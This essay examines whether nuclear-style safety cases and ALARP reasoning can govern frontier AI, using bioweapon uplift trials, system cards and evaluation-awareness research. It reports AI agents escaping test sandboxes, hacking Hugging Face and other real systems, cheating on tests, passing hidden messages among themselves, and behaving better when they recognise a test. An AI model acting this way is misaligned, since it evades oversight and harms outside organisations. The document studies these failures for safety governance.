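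Developers have since had to change their arguments as their models improved. Anthropic says that when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons, so it added stronger safeguards as a precaution. It could no longer rely on the argument from inability alone and needed one based on controls. Its report on the safeguards covers the threat, the measures, the results of attempts to defeat them, and whether the safeguards are sufficient overall.

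Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) looks more like a safety case. Its argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims, several with supporting claims. One claim, which no test can establish, is that the company has considered enough of the possible threats. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, the family of models under assessment, but nuclear regulators would not count that as an independent check.

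Outside reviewers have examined some of this work. An earlier Anthropic report, from February, claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR can only publish its disagreement, whereas HSE can reject an offshore safety case.

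### A worked example: the hazard and the baseline

Anthropic has published enough about biological weapons to show how far a developer could take an ALARP argument about them if it had to make one. Every step of the argument would need some judgement.

The developer would start by defining the hazard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic chose these scenarios and can revise them, as it did for novel weapons in its August risk report. An experienced biologist who wants to make a known weapon faster does not fit either scenario well.

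The developer then needs a baseline, which is what the same person could do without the model. The baseline could assume access to the internet alone, or to the internet plus every AI model already available. The second gives a lower figure for the added risk, and it becomes more lenient as models spread. If five companies sold equally dangerous models, each could point to the other four and claim to have added no risk. The European code accepts this kind of reasoning for model theft, exempting a model from the security measures if a more capable one is free to download. The choice of baseline is a policy question that experiments cannot answer.

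### The evidence of added risk

The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to teach themselves five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. 76 of them could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

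The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Predicted success on a typical task, from a model that pools all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

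The trial found no significant difference on the main measure, but the interval includes both a fall in the success rate from 6.6% to about 1.6% and a rise to about 17%. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 250 people in each group.

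Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A pooled analysis gave an 86% probability that AI improves success on a typical task. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

The trial supports the claim that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but not the claim that those models added no risk. One of the models was Claude Opus 4, and the result does not show whether Anthropic was right to adopt its precautions for that model. The trial would probably miss a doubling, so it is not the thorough search that HSE would count as some evidence of safety.

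The trial also left out parts of the hazard. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. They worked for pay and a bonus, and nobody knows how their persistence compares with an attacker's. Confidence in AI could also lead more people to try, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models, partly because the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

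Expert opinion is not a reliable replacement for trials. Specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated how well both groups would do, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks.

### Judging the newer models

Anthropic now treats its leading models as having reached CB-1. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company's own tests showed that Claude Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". This does not contradict the trial, because Fable 5 came out a year later and a test of knowledge or planning may not predict success in the laboratory. The company therefore relies on its safeguards for known weapons, but for new weapons it still argues that its models are not capable enough.

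That second argument is becoming harder to defend. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, said that this model also fell short of CB-2, partly because it had not overcome several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision externally and objected that most of the decision depended on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

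In November 2026 Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on demanding scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

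Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews such documents closely, agrees with the decision but doubts the method. He wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold, and is "not convinced" that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. Setting a rule in advance would address the first complaint. The time saved rose by nearly 80% from one model to the next while feasibility stayed low, and without such a rule, a company can give more weight to whichever figure supports release. The second complaint would remain, because small gains on a test do not show how close a model is to overcoming its last serious weakness.

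### Options and their cost

The table ranks the developer's main options roughly as ONR would, with the safest first. The ranking is itself open to dispute.

| Option | Effect on the hazard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do not release the model | Removes the risk from public use | Everyone loses the model's benefits |
| Remove dangerous material from the training data | Reduces what the model can teach | The model may be worse at legitimate biology |
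| Give full access only to vetted users | Reduces the number of people who could misuse the model | Researchers have to apply and wait |
| Block risky requests automatically | Stops many dangerous exchanges as they happen | Some harmless questions go unanswered or get a weaker answer |
| Review past exchanges and close accounts | Limits harm after an exchange has taken place | Staff time and users' privacy |

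Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of protection. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has looser ones.

The burden that automatic blocking places on users is partly measurable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at the June launch that safeguards on all subjects together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In biology, they blocked almost every question, including harmless ones, and passed the blocked questions to an older model. Constantin reports that in August the company rewrote its filter rules and cut these biology diversions by about 85%, while still blocking riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology. Under ALARP, Anthropic would have to show that the diversions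 it removed had prevented very little harm, or that the burden of keeping them was grossly disproportionate to the harm they prevented.

It isn't clear which losses a developer should count as costs of a safeguard. Lost production might include the revenue from a customer who leaves, but HSE has no obvious rule for a treatment that arrives a year late because the safeguard weakened a model's answer to a biologist. A developer that counts losses to others could justify weaker safeguards than one that counts only its own.

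The benefit is even harder to estimate. For example, a safeguard might cost £10 million a year and halve the chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people. At £2 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must pay for it unless the yearly chance of an attack is below one in 1,000. If the safeguard removes only a twentieth of the risk, that threshold rises to one in 100. The trial cannot supply the probability of an attack because it measured participants' success, not how many people would attempt one. ONR relies on qualitative judgements in security decisions for the same reason.

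### The risk that remains

Anthropic expresses the remaining risk in words. According to Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic rated the risks from both known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the new ones. The European code allows scores such as "moderate" in place of probabilities. But nobody can place "low" on HSE's scale, where the band that requires further effort covers a hundredfold range of risk to the public.

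Records of misuse provide a partial check. McPhillips reported for CNN in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked several accounts whose work could support the development of biological weapons. Over 30 days, the company identified about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity, though some may have been legitimate. A developer can count such cases before any disaster, as a gas company can count small leaks before any explosion, but the count includes only the users it noticed.

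The estimate also depends on the safeguards being switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 until April 2026 the biology filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse and fixed the fault, but acknowledged similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Any estimate of the remaining risk that assumed the filters covered all traffic was therefore wrong for those eleven months.

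## Does frontier AI resemble these cases?

In the earlier cases, the substitutes for good practice depended on certain facts about the technology and its regulator. For example, engineers could compare hydrogen with natural gas because they had decades of records on natural gas. A developer using the same kinds of evidence for a frontier model must rely on six premises.

| Premise | Why the evidence depends on it | Closest earlier case |
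|---|---|---|
| Developers can list the ways a model could cause harm | Nobody can test for a hazard that is missing from the list | The ignition at the Redcar test house |
| A known technology is similar enough to serve as a reference | Its controls or its level of risk take the place of good practice | Carbon dioxide and natural gas pipelines |
| Tests predict how a model behaves in use | Developers have little other evidence before release | Reactor protection software |
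| The system stays the same for long enough | Otherwise the evidence describes something nobody uses any more | The BWRX-300 reactor |
| Developers can confine and reverse the first use | A small trial limits the harm if the other evidence is wrong | The H100 Fife hydrogen trial |
| A body with expertise and power can withhold permission | Somebody has to be able to reject weak evidence | Carbon dioxide pipelines before the 2026 regulations |

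Strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. For instance, an incomplete list of hazards matters less if only a few people can use the model and the developer can switch it off.

### Listing the ways a model could cause harm

Several of the worst possible harms are already familiar. The European code names four that every signatory must assess, and governments have studied biological weapons and cyber attacks for decades. Developers also publish test results and safety concerns that could go into a hazard log, safety engineers' running record of each hazard and what is being done about it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) consider developers well placed in some ways to keep such a log.

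A general-purpose model is difficult to assess because it has no fixed job. A reactor's designer can write a fairly complete table of faults because the reactor only has to produce heat safely, but the same AI model might be used to write software and to advise a patient. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that safety always depends on context, and that trying to assess "general" safety makes the task intractable.

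People also disagree about which harms belong on the list. Some AI researchers count only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask how this threshold applies to a model that has learned a slightly different goal from the one its developers intended. The fault may be the same whether the damage is large or small, so it is odd to call it a hazard only when the damage passes a threshold that somebody has to choose.

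An incident in July 2026 shows that a list can include the right type of harm but miss how it happens. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cyber attack was on every developer's list. But these agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another in a shared software store and pooled what they found.

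The ignition at Redcar was similar, because engineers had expected explosions but not from air inside a pipe. Once they understood the cause, they could look for idle pipes elsewhere. Agents, unlike hydrogen, may find a way around a fix. OpenAI rebuilt its software store in early July, which wiped the messages, but by 8 July the agents had found a new way to exchange them.

Developers can therefore list broad types of harm, and more detailed hazards when a model has one specified use. These lists are enough for choosing barriers that work whatever route an agent takes, such as running a test on machines with no internet connection, but not for a quantified risk assessment, which requires a frequency for each route.

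### Finding a reference

Every frontier model has predecessors, and its developer knows much about how they were built and used. British pipeline engineers had less prior experience to draw on when they began work on carbon dioxide. The European code's comparison with a safe reference model is reasonable when the new model is a smaller version of the reference model with the same safeguards.

The comparison is less reliable between successive leading models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the instructions included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark for measuring how agents behave.

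| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result is right, Anthropic would have learned very little from testing Fable 5.1 about how that model's immediate successor would respond to being tested.

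Natural gas was also a misleading reference for carbon dioxide in some respects, but engineers could work out most of the differences from physics and toxicology. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting how a new model's behaviour will differ from the last one's.

Some writers use nuclear power as a reference in a looser sense. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys this work and reports that researchers who want to adapt nuclear safety regulation are quite optimistic. They mostly borrow methods, such as incident reporting or proof that a risk is below a threshold. A method can transfer even if the two hazards have little in common, but a level of risk or a set of controls can transfer only if the hazards are similar. The premise that frontier AI resembles a reference case therefore holds for less capable versions of a model that has already been assessed,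 and only weakly for the most capable models.

### Predicting behaviour from tests

AI is in one way much easier to test than a reactor, because developers can run tests in very large numbers. EDF and AREVA hesitated to commit to 50,000 tests of the EPR's protection software. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for one type of problem.

Developers can also compare tests with real use, because people use their models constantly. A reactor designer can rarely do this for a serious accident. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, made the comparison for OpenAI, using long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, so a developer that relied on the tests would have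 been too cautious.

The main objection is that many models can tell when they are being tested. A reactor's protection program receives the same numbers from a simulator as from real sensors, so it cannot behave differently in a test. A language model that detects a test might behave well only because it is being watched, behave badly because nothing in the simulation is real, or deliberately do poorly when tested for dangerous skills.

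Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to say which was which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family.

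Measurements like these have their own problems. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real conversations depended on which model had produced the conversation, which should have made no difference. Earlier studies did not correct for this. Even so, other methods point the same way:

- In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine models in a similar way and found scores of up to 0.83, or 0.95 for records of agents at work.
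- Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end, according to Li and colleagues.
- *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a search through the internal workings of six models, all of which represented tests and real use differently.
- Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

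Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, and a correct description moved its results in the opposite direction to a wrong one. This fits peralice's experiment, where the added line mentioned both a test and its purpose. It also makes OpenAI's result less reassuring. The largest gaps were in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, so a model that guesses better could start to look safer in tests than it is.

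Anthropic has studied evaluation awareness using tools that read a model's internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

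For reactor software, about 46,000 tests without a failure support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000, with 99% confidence. Suppose an AI model passes the same number of tests, but recognises 80% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 9,200 give evidence of how it behaves when it treats the situation as real, and they support a claim of only about one failure in 2,000. The developer could make up the difference by running 230,000 tests, which is feasible for AI, but no number would be enough if the model recognised every test. The developer would also have to know what share of the tests the model recognises, and the remaining tests would have to be typical of real use.

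A model can also mistake real life for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. In six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published the package.

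Some arguments depend less on the model's good behaviour. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* sets out a safety case for Google's then-current Gemini models, based on tests of whether they had the skills to deceive their developers. If a model lacks these skills, it hardly matters whether it would try. But one of the skills is working out what situation it is in, and that ability has been improving, so the argument gets weaker with each generation.

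Tests are therefore fairly good evidence of what a model can do, as long as it performs as well as it can, and weaker evidence of what it will do. Tests of an AI agent would have to match real demands, as tests of reactor software must, and the agent would also have to mistake them for real use. Nobody has shown how to guarantee the second condition.

### Keeping the system the same

An AI model can be more stable than a machine. Its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, do not corrode as a pipe does. A developer can store an exact copy and test it again years later.

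But new models arrive much faster than anyone could assess them by nuclear methods. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. At that rate, Google would release around 50 models in the almost two years that the first two steps of the BWRX-300's assessment took. Even the trial of novices in a biology laboratory gave its participants eight weeks, and the models they used were out of date by the time the results were published.

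People also use more than the model itself. When outside testers tried to measure Claude Fable 5 in June, its safety filter blocked some of their questions. They got either a refusal or an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, depending on how they had connected. In one Anthropic product, only a separate log recorded the switch. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring the whole service, including refusals and substitute answers. By August Anthropic had changed the filter's rules, so a June test of the whole service no longer described it.

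GE Hitachi avoided this problem by keeping its reactor design fixed during the assessment. An AI developer that froze its design for two years would lose its customers to competitors. Regulators could shorten the assessment or assess something that changes more slowly. ONR's approach to software suggests two candidates: the quality of the development process, and a simple protection system that stays in place while the rest changes. The developer would then repeat the most important tests for each model, as developers of reactor software must test each new version.

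So a particular model stays the same for long enough to be assessed, but the service around it and the developer's range of models do not. Assessing each model separately from scratch would not keep up with these changes.

### Confining and reversing the first use

SGN limited the possible harm from hydrogen by planning to supply only about 300 homes, which could go back to the existing gas network next to them. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can limit harm better in some respects. It can start with a few hundred vetted users and record everything they ask. It can change the safeguards for everyone overnight, whereas fitting a new valve in every home would take years. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June.

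These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor it. If a serious fault appears later, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies already downloaded. None of the earlier cases had this problem, because nobody can copy a reactor or a pipeline. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the models in its July incident.

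The incidents of 2026 raise a further problem because they happened before release, so the first use of a frontier model that can hurt outsiders may be its safety test. The main model in OpenAI's case was for internal research only. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. It also reports Meta's disclosure that its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

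The test house at Redcar kept its accident from reaching the public, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's test environments did not contain their incidents. At Anthropic, somebody had left the internet connection open, an ordinary mistake that a careful check would catch. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. At OpenAI, the agents found flaws in the controls that nobody knew about. Such flaws are harder to guard against, because the controls have to withstand a system that is searching for a way out.

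Both companies' records were valuable only once people looked at them. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. At OpenAI, one team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled the first security problem in early July did not know how significant the agent's use of the board was. The Hugging Face break-in followed within a week.

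OpenAI locked away the main model's weights and delayed some of its training, but not everything could be reversed afterwards. A company can replace a stolen password but can't undo the exposure of private data. In the worst of Anthropic's cases, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's records. The malicious package was online for only about an hour, but 15 real systems ran it in that time.

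A developer can confine and withdraw a hosted model if the test environment is secure and somebody reads the logs, but it cannot do either once it has released the model's weights. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

### Withholding permission

Some public bodies now have both knowledge and power. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute helped create EvalDetectBench. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and The Next Web reported that month that the office's powers include restricting a model's access to the market. The American government made Anthropic withdraw its models in June.

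But the Institute has no legal power to stop a release, and the American government used a law meant for exports without publishing a standard of evidence. The AI Office comes closest to a safety regulator, and Euronews called the incidents its first enforcement test. In October the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying the Euronews report). The requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

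By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a company found at fault could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The EU's AI Act may not cover either company's incidents, because it exempts research and the incidents took place during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

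HSE had a similar gap in its powers over carbon dioxide pipelines, but the law changed before any pipeline was in use. The AI Office gained its powers after the products were on sale, and it mostly has to act after a problem appears. Nobody needs its consent to release a model.

Consent before release would not have prevented the July incident at OpenAI either, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model. The consent requirement would have had to cover the test environment or the training. Nuclear regulators control these earlier stages, including construction. For AI, expertise and power are spread across several places, but no public body has both, along with a general right to refuse permission in advance.

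### Whether to borrow from nuclear and other high-hazard industries

Supporters of borrowing from other industries argue that AI developers should not have to invent safety management from nothing. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) notes that industries such as nuclear power and defence have accepted safety cases for six decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes adapting them to frontier models, while *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws on HSE and ONR practice to discuss how much risk to accept. *Affirmative safety* (2024) goes furthest in placing the burden of proof on the developer. It would have AI developers show that their risks are below a set level, just as American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

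Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI researchers have borrowed only part of the method. Most published proposals are about whether a finished model is safe to release. In other industries, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because of the decisions engineers made while developing it, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The 2026 incidents strengthen this criticism, because a safety case that began at release would not have covered them.

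They also suggest ALARP as a way to handle a tiny chance of human extinction, which would otherwise seem infinitely serious. A developer could release a model once the cost of reducing the risk further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The arithmetic makes this doubtful. At £2 million per death, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of £16 billion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend as much as £160 billion to remove that chance. If the chance were one in a billion, the limit would be £160 million. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell these two probabilities apart, so the calculation could justify almost any decision.

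Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its demanding requirements. A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a threshold society has already set for a specified use. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, the same as HSE's limit for the public. AI companies promise to avoid a "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a figure, and choose for themselves how much risk to accept. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and let others decide how much is acceptable. In the AI Now Institute's announcement of the paper, Khlaaf complains that "vague claims of capabilities" are replacing proven methods.

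This is a strong objection to the European code and Anthropic's risk reports, where the developer sets its own criteria. It applies less well to some hazards. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about AI in military and other critical systems, where the use can be specified. They treat misuse as separate from safety engineering, so their argument doesn't cover a stranger who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. In April 2025 they also called it speculative to say that models have the autonomy to inflict harm, but OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

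Their preferred approach is easier to follow where the use is narrow. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes comparing the risks and benefits of using a complex model for one safety-critical task with those of the alternatives. A research plan on ONR's website sets out work towards a framework for AI components in nuclear plants, but neither document is about general-purpose chatbots.

Opponents of strict requirements emphasise what people lose when a useful technology is delayed. US Vice President JD Vance has said that the AI future will not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". OpenAI argues in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that capable models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, drew a similar lesson from the attack on his company, saying that safety requires "broad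 access to AI for every defender". If defenders had to wait two years for an assessment, attackers might by then have an equally good model from elsewhere.

That is a good reason for a company to give vetted defenders early access. It is a weaker reason to release a model to everybody, since attackers would get it at the same time. Some people who take the risks seriously have a separate objection to safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to defend a conclusion may stop looking for reasons to doubt it, which is also a familiar complaint about safety cases in older industries.

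None of these writers goes through the six premises, but their arguments imply different responses when one of them fails.

| What fails | Supporters of adapted safety cases | Critics such as Khlaaf and Myers West | Opponents of strict requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of harms is incomplete | Keep a hazard log and leave a wider safety margin | Assess the model only for specified uses | Correct problems as they appear |
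| There is no good reference | Build the case on evidence about the model itself | Use a threshold that society has set | Compare the model with others already on sale |
| Tests do not predict behaviour | Rely on controls that work even if the model misbehaves | Keep the model out of critical systems | Learn from real use |
| The system changes too fast | Assess the development process and repeat key tests | Assess each significant change before critical use | Release without waiting for an assessment |
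| The first use cannot be confined or reversed | Delay release, or keep the model hosted | Do not use it where lives depend on it | Give defenders access so that they can prepare |
| Nobody can withhold permission | Use outside reviewers until a regulator exists | Settle acceptable risk democratically first | Leave the decision to developers |

The first two groups are closer than their language suggests, because both would stop relying on a model's good behaviour if tests cannot show that the model is safe. Nuclear regulators take the same approach when they recommend a simple conventional system alongside an AI one.

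The third group's approach depends most on being able to undo mistakes. Correcting problems as they appear is reasonable for a hosted model whose developer reads the logs and can switch it off the same day. This approach is much harder to defend for open weights, although the broad access Delangue wants is often a reason given for publishing them.
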